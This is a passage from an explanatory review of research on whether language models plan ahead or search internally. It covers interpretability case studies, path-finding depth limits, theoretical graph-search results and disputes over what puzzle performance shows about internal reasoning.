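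Another published example is less convincing. The model computed a tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid) with the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Suppressing a feature for "2" made it switch to a recursive program that gave wrong answers. But the earliest such feature was active at the word "find" in the instructions, presumably before the model had read what to find. A model that reads from left to right can't have planned a formula by then. The intervention may just have disturbed the model in a way that happened to meet the criteria.

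### Choosing a word and comparing plans

Search requires more than representing something that comes later. In the block problem from the start of this debate, a planner that searches has to follow "pick up B" far enough to find that stacking B on C too early causes problems, then compare that with moving C first.

Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to comparing plans in the carrot couplet, where it had two candidate endings active at once. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as considering several possibilities, but they didn't show that the model worked out a line for each ending and compared the results. Both words might have become active by association because they rhyme with "grab it", and the model might then have written towards the stronger one.

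Latent planning and search can also occur without each other. A model that recited a memorised plan might represent its last action from the beginning, which would be latent planning without search. A program that explores every state in order of distance from the start is searching, but it does not represent the final action until it reaches the goal.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested something nearer to a planning problem. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point, and the model has to name the first step towards a given end point without writing anything down first. The paths all look alike near the centre, so the model can't choose from the first links alone. It has to connect the centre to the end point internally.

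The researchers lengthened the paths until each model did no better than guessing. A small network trained from scratch managed three steps. GPT-4o reached five after extra training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with its reasoning trace switched off and a few examples in the prompt. The standard was lenient, since a model only had to do detectably better than chance. Models trained on five-step problems could handle up to eight steps, although training directly on problems of six to eight steps had failed. So part of the difficulty was discovering the method. Models taught to write out their steps solved 20-step problems after very little practice.

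These models computed several steps towards a goal internally, but they may not have compared any alternatives. The attention patterns in the small network suggest that it usually started at the end point and followed the links back to the centre. Each point on a path has only one point before it, so working backwards involves no choices. Xu and colleagues examined attention patterns only in the small network, so it isn't clear how GPT-4o or GPT-5.4 found their answers.

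In principle, a network of this type could carry out a search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* describes one that performs a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes before trying another. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) calculates that with $k$ layers, this network can look ahead

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, or 33 steps with eight layers. Its training data have to include suitable written steps, however. Xu and colleagues' small network also had eight layers but learned to look only three steps ahead on a different task, using examples that gave just the final answer. What an architecture allows can be very different from what a model learns.

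Other studies of larger or more general models use "search" or "reasoning" in a different sense:

- Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, had models list as many animals as they could. As a model ran out of strongly active animals in one category, such as sea animals, it became more likely to switch to another. This is searching through memory, which is closer to retrieval than to planning.
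- Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of internal representations of words that a model might say, with many examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5. With these suppressed, a model can still write fluently but has trouble with more complex unspoken reasoning. This is good evidence of internal reasoning steps, though a model can reason through several steps without weighing one plan against another.
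- *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) does look for branching alternatives, but in written traces.

None of these studies shows that a general language model internally represents alternative sequences of actions, evaluates them and chooses one. Ma and Rui cite evidence that a chess-playing network learned to look ahead, but that is a specialised system.

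The mechanism may exist despite the missing evidence, since most of the detailed work has been on small or fairly old models, and on rhymes and grammar instead of long plans. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reasoning models might plan more because reinforcement learning makes them continue from their own mistakes, which adds pressure to prepare for what comes later. In ordinary training, a wrong early word doesn't affect later predictions, because the training text replaces it with the right one.

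### What each side infers from behaviour

Researchers who test models on planning problems and puzzles mostly don't look inside the network, but some draw conclusions about what happens there.

Kambhampati's argument is that a model does a fixed amount of work per token. Maar and colleagues accept that this applies to planning inside the network. But they point out that people are also limited as general planners and still plan ahead when they speak, so a model could do simpler kinds of planning within the same limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyme is an example. Kambhampati's argument implies a limit on how much a network can plan before it writes a token, but doesn't rule out planning altogether. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the limit is fairly tight in practice.

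The Apple group used a failure to draw a conclusion about the process, which Mirzadeh said wasn't logical or intelligent. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer about programs whose workings we know. A* only searches, yet it ran out of time on every large Blocksworld problem that Bohnet and colleagues gave it. GPT-4o solved fewer problems when a program made it search explicitly than when it wrote a plan directly. A system can search and still fail because there are too many states, it misjudges them, or it makes a mistake in writing out the answer.

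The group's broader claim, that the models hadn't learned a method that works on puzzles of any size, is better supported. But a model without such a method might still search on small ones.

Lawsen draws the more limited conclusion that a model which can write a program for the Tower of Hanoi knows how to solve it. That is reasonable if "knows" means that the model can state a correct method, but writing the program doesn't show whether the model searches for a solution.

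Dellibarda Varela and colleagues make the boldest claim about search, describing reasoning models as random searchers, tuned by reinforcement learning, in a state space that researchers barely understand. Their results fit this description but can also be explained without it. Gemini's solution for 100 pairs in River Crossing follows a simple repeated pattern, which may not require search. The two copies of Gemini that moved disks back and forth may have been searching unsuccessfully, but a model that wrote plausible legal moves without evaluating them would do the same.

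Corrêa and colleagues judge planning only by whether the plans are valid, which requires no inference about the network. Their results are therefore not evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro compares alternative plans internally. Even in Sokoban, where a fixed rule is least likely to be enough, learned rules of thumb might solve some of the easier problems, and any search could take place in the trace rather than inside the network.

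Success on a task that normally calls for search doesn't always show how a model solved it. For example, the small maze models trained on swapped traces must have found their routes without using the written search. Their scores are compatible with either internal search or learned shortcuts that work on mazes of that type.
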